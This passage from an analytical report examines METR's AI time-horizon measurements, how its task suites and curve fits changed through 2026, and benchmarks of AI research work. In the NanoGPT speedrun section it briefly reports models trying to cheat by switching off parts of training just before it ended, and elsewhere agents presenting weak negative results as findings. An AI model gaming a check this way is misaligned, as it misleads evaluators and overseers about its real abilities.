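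Most of the alternative methods lower the 50% horizon, but most of their results stay inside the published intervals. METR therefore still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. That is fair, but an interval of 5 to 66 hours is so wide that almost any method would give a result inside it.

### Nguyen and Fithian's four versions

The calculation assumes that each doubling of task length lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount. This convenient assumption may not hold. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested it on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, comparing four versions of the calculation.

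The first version was METR's usual one, with a separate α and β for each system. The second used the same slope, β, for all of them. METR had already found that a shared slope predicted unseen results better, presumably because separate slopes mostly fit noise. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about a system's reliability. Nguyen and Fithian used the shared-slope version as their baseline.

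Their third version replaces log₂(t) in the formula with f(log₂(t)), where f is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The curve can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can never fall. It converts the time a task takes humans into the task's difficulty for AI, and all 26 systems share it. METR had previously tried a separate spline for each system and got no improvement.

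The fourth version comes from item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students at the same time. It estimates a separate difficulty for each task from the results of all the AI systems. The time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty on average, but a single task or a whole family of tasks can be harder or easier than that time suggests.

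This version also accounts for how similar repeated runs of the same task are. If the runs were independent, as the baseline assumes, the system should have passed every run or failed every run in about 60% of system-task pairs, but the actual figure was 83%. Running one task eight times therefore reveals much less than running eight different tasks once each, and METR can't make up for a shortage of long tasks by repeating the ones it has.

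To compare the versions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each version to four groups and used it to predict the fifth. They repeated this until every group had been the one predicted. They scored the predictions on 12 measures, combining four scoring methods with three ways of weighting the tasks. One method was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). If the predicted chance of a pass is 80%, the penalty is 0.64 when the run fails and 0.04 when it passes.

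Two other scores test the horizons directly by penalizing failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and passes on longer ones. For the 50% horizon, the two penalties are equal. For the 80% horizon, the penalty for a failure is four times the penalty for a pass, because an agent should rarely fail tasks shorter than that horizon.

The shared slope beat METR's usual version on 11 of the 12 measures, and both new versions had better average scores than the shared slope on all 12. The gains come largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The new versions describe GPT-4-era models better, but the fitted curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the new versions do little to settle how capable the latest models are.

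### Does every doubling mean the same?

The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes. A 25-minute task in METR's suite is hardly harder for an AI system than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Suppose difficulty rises by 1 point with each doubling of task length outside the flat stretch and by 0.2 points inside it. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings. Going from 3 to 30 minutes would require an improvement of about 0.7 points, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would require 3.3. (These slopes are invented, but the pattern is the one that Nguyen and Fithian found.)

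They don't establish why the stretch is flat. One possible cause is the overhead in the human times. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's contractors spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions and working out how to submit. With that much overhead, one task could easily take a person twice as long as another without being harder for a model.

The flat stretch distorts METR's trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response version also gives each system a general ability score, without converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the item-response version's own horizons match them. METR's straight-line assumption averages over the flat stretch, so equal steps on its graph correspond fairly well to equal gains in ability.

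But then the numbers on the axis aren't quite time horizons. Readers can treat the graph as a scale of ability, on which doublings are comparable but the minutes are only approximate, or they can take the minutes literally and accept that some doublings are much easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

Their result is more troubling for future thresholds, because nobody knows the shape of the spline beyond 30 hours, where it could turn flat or steep. If it were flat between 40 and 160 hours, a small improvement might move a model across several legal tiers at once. Checks based on a straight line wouldn't detect a flat stretch, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics in their November 2026 update.

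### How the doubling time depends on the starting date

To measure progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. For 2019 to 2025, the original study found 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. METR's table of January 2026 gives very different answers for different starting dates:

| Models released | Doubling time, TH1.0 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year at the TH1.1 rate |
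|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The 196.5-day figure combines results from two task suites, because METR didn't re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their TH1.0 values instead. Both versions show faster growth for later starting dates, so the choice of window affects the estimate even when the suite stays the same.

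Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time used. A model with a 12-hour time horizon would need 3.8 doublings to reach 167 hours, which is about a month of full-time work. That would take just over two years if the horizon doubled every 196.5 days, or about 11 months if it doubled every 88.6 days.

Progress may have accelerated. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was clearly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents might explain faster growth after 2024. But their original study included only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, and they had low confidence in the trend for those years. METR's January table gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the period since 2024. Choosing the later period because it looks faster would also exaggerate the evidence for acceleration.

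A forecast is far more sensitive to the doubling time than to any one model's measured horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If its true horizon were half that, models would reach a one-month horizon about 0.6 years later than forecast, whereas if the doubling time were twice as long, they would reach it 4.8 years later.

### What outsiders can repeat

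Outsiders such as Nguyen and Fithian can use METR's public code and data to refit the curves, change the weights or choose another starting date. A regulator could write this part of the method into a protocol precisely enough for two laboratories to get the same number from the same records.

Refitting can expose a poor formula, but it can't correct mistakes in the records. Even the noise in the human times is hard for outsiders to study. According to the discussion below Moss's article, the public data include only one human time per task, whereas METR could use the separate attempts behind it.

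Even METR cannot repeat some of the original runs, because some of the older models are no longer publicly available. A new version of the test may therefore lack its own measurements for the early part of the trend.

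## How often the method has changed

A regulator can compare this year's models with last year's only if both were measured with the same method. Between March 2025 and November 2026, METR revised its task suite twice, moved to different testing software, corrected an error in its curve and warned readers not to trust the top of its scale. Some of these revisions barely changed the published values, while others shifted a model's horizon by more than half.

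### March 2025: TH1.0

TH1.0 dates from 19 March 2025, when METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The paper uses task length as its scale because agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a job but had trouble stringing many steps together.

In early 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The task suite seemed able to measure much longer horizons, since 14 of its 170 tasks took people eight hours or more. Going from 50 minutes to eight hours takes about 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the rate METR had measured, so models should have reached eight hours in early 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about a year earlier than projected.

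### January 2026: TH1.1

METR released TH1.1 in January 2026. By then it had used TH1.0 to estimate horizons for 33 models, and the strongest of them failed few of the tasks. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. But the share of these long tasks with a measured human time fell from 43% to 16%, so METR extended the range mostly with tasks whose human times are estimated.

METR also changed the rest of the suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53 of those it kept. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both, so human times changed for 26 tasks in all. The other 102 tasks, or 45% of the new suite, carried over unchanged.

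METR also switched its testing software from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute that many other evaluators use. It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. It skipped some because they were no longer available or would have needed a heavily modified scaffold, and others because they had been far from the frontier at release and would hardly have affected the trend.

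The table below lists the changes for models with two published values. The last row shows the March 2026 correction, which came after the switch to TH1.1.

| Model | Earlier 50% horizon | Later 50% horizon | Change | What METR revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% | Tasks |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | Tasks and software |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% | Tasks and software |
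| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | +18% | Tasks and software |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | +29% | Tasks and software |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% | Tasks and software |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% | Tasks and software |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 14 h 30 min | 11 h 59 min | −17% | Curve fit |

If the legal threshold were three hours, GPT-5 would have been below it in TH1.0 and above it in TH1.1. The change of tasks in TH1.1 also affected comparisons between models. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon more than 50% longer than the March 2023 version in TH1.0, but the two are practically the same in TH1.1.

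METR points out that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. The November 2023 GPT-4 is an exception, since its new value of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the old intervals show how far an estimate might move if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so the estimates should have moved much less.

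In TH1.1, the horizons of older models mostly fell and those of newer models rose, which makes progress look faster. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times that of the first GPT-4 in TH1.0 and 91 times in TH1.1. The models and their release dates are the same in both versions, so the revised horizons alone shortened the doubling time since 2023.

### Was it the tasks or the software?

When two things change at once, a before-and-after comparison can't show which of them mattered. METR therefore ran three models in all four combinations of old and new tasks with old and new software. These are their 50% horizons in minutes:

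| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed. For o3, the new tasks clearly made a larger difference than the new software, Inspect. Inspect shortened o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but lengthened it by 3% on the new ones. For GPT-4o, changing either the tasks or the software alone cut the horizon by about a third, and changing both cut it by a little under half, so the fall does not divide neatly between them.

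Two more models were tested only on the old tasks. With Inspect, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270. All these estimates have wide intervals, and some of the change is due to chance in individual runs.

To reduce the effect of noise, METR compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because they were sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. The other three models showed no significant difference. METR concluded that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes in TH1.1. The evidence supports this conclusion for the models as a group, but a regulator concerned with one model near a threshold would want that model's results in both systems.

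### 3 March 2026: an error in the curve

On 20 February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its public page with a horizon of about 14.5 hours. Eleven days later it corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, and the figure dropped to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the correction changed the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

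Regularisation adds a penalty to a statistical fit to keep its parameters from taking extreme values. In METR's formula, β is the amount by which a model's log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles, and too strong a penalty on β would make the fitted curve too shallow. The published figures for Opus 4.6 fit that explanation. After the correction, its 50% horizon fell while its 80% horizon rose from 63 minutes to about 70. By METR's formula, these horizons correspond to a β of about 0.37 before the correction and 0.41 after it.

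A shallow curve does most damage to strong models because their 50% point is a long way from most of the data. Suppose a model passes 83% of one-hour tasks, which means log-odds of 1.6. If β is 0.40, the log-odds reach zero after four doublings, at 16 hours. If β is 0.44, they get there after 3.64 doublings, at about 12 hours 26 minutes, which is 22% shorter. Now take an older model that passes 55% of one-hour tasks. The same change in β moves its horizon from 85 minutes to 82, a difference of only 3%. (The numbers are invented.)

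An error like this can go unnoticed while models are weak, then become large just as the results start to matter for safety decisions.

### May 2026: a ceiling at 16 hours

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it put a notice on its page about values above 16 hours. The notice didn't change any published values. METR had already acknowledged in its January announcement that TH1.1 had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do.

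The trend even gave an approximate date. In January's table, Opus 4.5 was at 5 hours 20 minutes, 1.6 doublings short of 16 hours. Those doublings would take 140 days at the growth rate METR measured for models since 2024, or 207 days at the rate since 2023. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, models would reach the limit between April and June 2026.

A March entry in METR's *Notes* describes an exercise in which staff pretended to have much stronger AI, with a horizon of about 200 hours. The suite could not have confirmed that a model had such a horizon. Lee observed in April that nobody could even tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

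TH2 arrived 196 days after the notice. If horizons kept growing at either of those rates, they would have become 2.8 to 4.6 times as long in that time, rising from 16 hours to between 45 and 74. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol during this period but considered none of the three figures robust. So for more than six months, which included the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best-known measure of long tasks couldn't give a dependable number for the strongest models, and nobody could have used it to check whether they met a 40-hour legal threshold.

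### November 2026: TH2

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on 20 November 2026, under a title that refers to both the rapid improvement of models and the growing difficulty of measuring it. The update is wider in scope than TH1.0 and TH1.1, which estimated a single quantity. It gathers evidence from METR's capability evaluations on whether public models could speed up AI research and development.

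The new tasks for measuring the time horizon are much longer than the original ones, so the strongest models should again fail some of them. Some of the new tasks are also more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's account of a report by MIT Technology Review.

Timing people on tasks this long would be expensive. At METR's earlier rates of $50 to $100 an hour, four attempts at a 200-hour task would cost $40,000 to $80,000 before bonuses. Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to how they estimated difficulty and timed people. An error in the estimates for the longest tasks would affect the very models that regulators would most want to measure accurately.

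Open-endedness affects how the hours should be interpreted. If the longer tasks in a suite are also more open-ended, a model may fail them because they are long, because they are vague, or both. Human time is the curve's only input, so all of these failures would appear to be effects of length. The diagnostic plots that Nguyen and Fithian recommend could show whether the new tasks are harder for AI than their length predicts.

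The main finding did not change in the new version. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities still improve exponentially, although models did much worse on separate tasks that require judgement. Kinniment and colleagues also include a section of robustness checks, which is sensible because defensible choices in the analysis had changed the best models' estimated horizons by a third or more over the preceding year.

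### Which revisions break the comparison?

Correcting an error in the curve does the least harm. METR keeps the records of its runs, so it can recalculate every model's value, and the new values are comparable with each other. They are not comparable with the values cited in earlier documents. If a regulator had classified Opus 4.6 on 1 March 2026 using a threshold of 14 hours, the model would have been above the threshold that day and below it two days later. The regulator should then revisit the decision, because it would have rested on a mistake.

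Repairing a faulty task is more complicated, because the old runs were attempts at a different task. The evaluator has to run every model again, and can't do that for a model its developer has withdrawn. METR ran the first GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before those models were withdrawn, but only in the old software.

In principle, extending the range of task lengths should be almost as harmless as correcting the curve. For a model with a horizon of four minutes and a β of 0.6, METR's formula gives a 1.6% chance of passing an eight-hour task. Because the curve already predicts failure, failing such a task moves the model's estimate very little. Adding long tasks should therefore help to measure strong models and barely change the estimates for weak ones.

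But GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% for one version of the model and 57% for the other. The added long tasks are very unlikely to be the cause, and the new software can't be the cause for the March version. Chance variation between runs may explain part of the fall, but much of it probably came from changes to shorter tasks. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so at least 42 of the 73 added tasks are shorter than that. METR accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better suite. It had no strict criteria for selecting tasks, so it could not add more and be sure of measuring the same thing.

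Changing the task suite breaks the comparison between old and new horizons, and recalculation cannot repair it because the two sets of numbers measure performance on different sets of tasks. Running the same models on both suites connects the numbers only loosely, because the ratio between them varies by model. Moving from TH1.0 to TH1.1 multiplied GPT-5's horizon by 1.55 and Opus 4.5's by 1.11, so a three-hour threshold in the old version has no exact equivalent in the new one.

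METR's public data cover both versions, so an analyst could recalculate the horizons from only the 102 tasks that METR left unchanged. If GPT-5's horizon were still much higher in TH1.1, the cause would have to be the software or chance. If the difference disappeared, the cause would be the tasks that METR added, removed or rewrote.

Revisions to the method usually change the growth rate less than they change the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), adjusted the human times for failed attempts, small samples and tasks that no person completed. No variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. However, counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. AI wrote nearly all of the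 code, so the exact percentages need checking, but METR also expected that dropping failed attempts would lower the horizons.

If METR adopted that treatment, the estimate for Opus 4.6 would rise from 12 hours to around 15 to 18, without any change to the model or any new tasks. The analysis also doesn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time could be wrong as well. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

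Changing the tasks can affect the trend more than changing the treatment of human times. The doubling time since 2023 became about a fifth shorter in TH1.1, which is twice the largest change in ErnestScribbler's variations.

### Ten months per version

TH1.0 was current for just over ten months and TH1.1 for just under ten. Within TH1.1, the January values for recent models stood for 33 days before the correction, and the warning about the upper range came 14 weeks after the release.

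The Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, when TH1.0 was the only version it could have named, and its text was still the same in September 2026. By then METR had stopped adding models to TH1.0 and replaced it, corrected the replacement, and found it too easy for the newest models. If the Code had named TH1.0, it would have referred to a series that ends with models from November 2025.

A technical standard that took longer to write would be in a worse position. If a committee had started work on the day METR announced TH1.0 and needed three years, it would finish in March 2028. At ten months per version, METR would be on its fourth or fifth version by then, and the committee would have had to either publish an obsolete suite or reopen its draft every year.

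Readers already mix up the versions. Newsroom America attributes a doubling time of four months to the original plot, but METR's original figure was seven months. A value close to four months comes from TH1.1, and only for models since 2023. METR's page labels the two versions clearly, but its dated list of updates omits the switch between them. A citation of a horizon therefore needs both the version and the date, because "TH1.1" alone doesn't show whether the value for Opus 4.6 predates the correction.

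METR could try to make a version last longer by including much harder tasks from the start. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every 196 days becomes about 48 times longer, and one that doubles every 131 days becomes about 330 times longer. If the horizon starts at 16 hours, the suite would need tasks of roughly 760 hours at the slower rate and 5,300 hours at the faster one. METR would have to rely on estimates for 5,300-hour tasks, because timing one person on a single task would take more than two and a half years of full-time work, which is most of the three years the suite was supposed to last.

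## Test suites for AI research engineering, and measures from real research work

Measuring a time horizon requires knowing how long every task takes a human, and nobody can collect these times for tasks that would take thousands of hours. Research-engineering suites, whose tasks come from the work of building AI, can avoid part of this problem. Evaluators give people and agents the same task and the same number of hours, then compare how far each gets.

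### RE-Bench: people and agents on the same clock

The seven machine-learning problems that METR counts as eight-hour tasks began as a separate benchmark, RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR published in November 2024. In one, the contestant has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model without changing what the script does. In another, the contestant writes a fast program for a graphics chip. A third starts with a trained model that has been partly scrambled, and the contestant has to recover as much of its performance as possible. The others include predicting good settings for a large training run from small experiments, and building a language model without using division or exponentials.

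Each problem comes with a working but mediocre starting solution, a scoring function and a strong reference solution. The raw scores are in different units, such as running time or prediction error, so Wijk and colleagues put them on one scale:

normalised score = (contestant's score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

If the starting solution scores 100 and the reference solution scores 180, a contestant who reaches 140 gets 0.5, and one who reaches 200 gets 1.25. This keeps information that a pass-or-fail grade would lose.

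Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. In 82% of them the expert made some progress, and in 24% the result matched or beat the reference. They then compared the experts with agents built on models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The ranking depended on the time limit:

| Total time per problem | Who did better |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents, with four times the experts' score |
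| 8 hours | The experts, narrowly |
| 32 hours | The experts, with twice the best agent's score |

Two hours is little time for a person who has to read unfamiliar code before changing anything. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, so they had tried many ideas before most experts had one working. But the experts gained more from extra time.

Experts and agents could also divide their total time into separate attempts and keep the best result. The experts' 32-hour result was the best of several eight-hour attempts, while the agents often did better with many short ones. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a certain improvement in any half-hour attempt. Its chance of finding it is 34% with four attempts and 99.9% with 64. But if every half-hour attempt starts from scratch, the agent will never find an improvement that takes three hours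 of connected work.

In 2024, whether agents outperformed experts at AI research engineering depended on the time budget. A regulator using RE-Bench would therefore need the whole curve of scores against time. METR's time-horizon calculation discards that curve, since it counts a run as a pass if it reaches the experts' average score after eight hours. The 2024 rankings are also out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every run on one of the problems, and the old comparison can't show how today's agents would compare with experts given 32 hours.

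### Competitions and replications

OpenAI's MLE-bench, also from 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive model. A program places the agent's entry on the human leaderboard. In the first results, o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. The human competitors didn't work under the agent's time limit, so a medal doesn't show how the two compare given equal time. Many winning methods are also public.

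PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether an agent can reproduce the main results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, writing the code from scratch. OpenAI divided the work into 8,316 separate requirements, and a language model checks which ones the agent has met. The best agent at launch, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%. Automatic grading makes it affordable to check so many requirements, but the scores then depend on the grader as well as the agent.

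OpenAI later reported results on both tests in its system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. It used only some of the competitions and papers, so these scores don't extend the original series. In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues still counted MLE-bench and RE-Bench among the best-known tests of their kind. Newer suites include PostTrainBench, in which an agent must improve a small language model's answers within a fixed time, and MLS-Bench, in which it must improve known machine-learning methods while changing only a limited part of the code.

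In all these suites, someone else has already decided what counts as an improvement, so an agent can do very well without choosing a question worth answering.

### Developers' own suites

Developers also test models on private tasks, which other companies can't train on. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small language model. It estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up. The average speed-up was about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

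The speed-up has no fixed maximum, so the task can still rank models. But it is no longer much use for comparing models with people, because we can't infer from the time a person needs to reach 4x how long 52x would take, or whether a person could reach it at all.

In a system card from late 2025, Anthropic described all its AI research evaluations as close to saturation. Saturation is a particular problem when a developer uses a test to rule out danger. A low score is decent evidence that a model can't yet automate research, but the developer loses that evidence once the model scores high, even though a high score doesn't show that the model can automate research.

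Anthropic therefore had to rely more on other kinds of evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed that section and did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the case depended substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including the internal suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey.

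METR had doubts about the survey because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. A more basic problem is that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced open-source programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%. Those tools are long out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

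Counts of output have a different weakness, which is that they can rise without research getting faster. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. This could mean much faster research, or just longer programs and more experiments that lead nowhere.

System cards can also leave out relevant evidence. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Sol's 81-page system card doesn't mention this help.

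### What does a 1% improvement cost?

An hour of a person's work costs a different amount from an hour of an agent's, and experiments also use expensive chips, so equal hours are a strange basis for comparing the two. METR's "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes, compares them by money instead. It is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

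METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps.

To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

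In a hypothetical example, an agent gains 0.6% after spending $500, 1.2% after $3,000 and 1.3% after $10,000. People who spend $2,500 for each 1% would gain 0.2%, 1.2% and 4% for the same amounts. The expenditure horizon is $3,000, where the agent's gain equals that of people.

Six models each started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though he considered most of them simple changes to settings. The models also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it ended.

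The 1.5% gain is far smaller than Anthropic's 52x speed-up, probably more because of the different starting points than the different models. Code that nobody has optimised has plenty of easy gains left, whereas volunteers had already spent nearly two years improving the speedrun. Much frontier research is closer to the speedrun, so a large speed-up on unoptimised code may be a poor guide to how much faster an AI company can improve its best methods.

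The estimate that a 1% gain costs people $2,500 is very uncertain, as METR stresses, and the cost can't have been constant. The speedrun's 33-fold speed-up amounts to about 350 successive gains of 1%, which would have cost almost $900,000 at $2,500 each, but METR estimates that all the human work on the speedrun cost about $250,000. The early gains were presumably much cheaper. If each 1% gain now costs people more than $2,500, the estimates of the agents' horizons are too low.

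Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 Prime Intellect project in which other agents did better on the same contest. Those agents searched through training configurations on a large scale and, by the company's account, beat its human baseline. METR's test doesn't cover models released since then, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it looked only at agents working alone, whereas researchers mostly use them as assistants. METR expects that a person who used an agent wisely would get more for the money than either could alone, but its earlier experiments included cases where people did worse with AI than without it.

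### Research that needs judgement

The expenditure horizon still depends on measuring time, and much research has no measure that clear. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, therefore included tasks that require judgement. One was the exercise in which models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

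A failing mark for an evaluation design could mean anything from a worthless proposal to one that an hour's revision would fix, and summaries of the exercise differ on how close the best designs came to passing. The result is therefore better evidence that a weakness in judgement exists than of how large it is. A small group of researchers from one organisation may also share particular tastes.

Models may be weaker here because developers improve them with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. This is easiest when a program can check for success. A program can test whether code runs, but the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that recent progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress on work that is harder to check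 may not have sped up similarly.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents' judgement on whole research projects with a method they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the questions from two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission. The agents failed to answer the questions. They couldn't look up the answers, because nobody had published them, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

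The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credits, their own computer and web access. They did all the engineering without help. The two papers still received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and both reviewers were confident in their rejections.

The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and then presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course again. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. Other AI tools reviewed their drafts dozens of times and never accepted one, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

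Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues describe defects that an unsympathetic reader can't have invented, such as papers that broke explicit length limits.

Blind peer review would remove some of that bias, and AI-written papers have already passed it, but its decisions are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give a 64% chance of at least one acceptance.

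### OpenAI's records of delegated work

Another way to assess whether agents can do research is to look at the research people already delegate to them. OpenAI published a first set of such measurements in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), along with the claim that it now had an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

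OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the follow-up of 18 November, gives estimated success rates by task length. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work can look finished and still need a lot of human correction.

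The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that the rise may partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring (79% success) and serving code (25% success), and monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the model. The bias can also go the other way, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work.

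In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. This is good evidence that researchers find agents useful, but OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and heavy use doesn't show how much faster the research goes. When OpenAI asked, researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models.

### Naam's 16 minutes

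The writer Ramez Naam thinks data of this kind discredit the benchmark horizons. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

The benchmark horizons Naam compares these with are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. He predicted the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index. In METR's earlier data, each five-point increase on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. If that relationship has changed for stronger models, his estimate of the gap is wrong. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would imply.

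His choice of the 80% level has a large effect. METR's formula can turn OpenAI's four published success rates into rough horizons, if each range of task lengths counts as a single length in its middle (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours):

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
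| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

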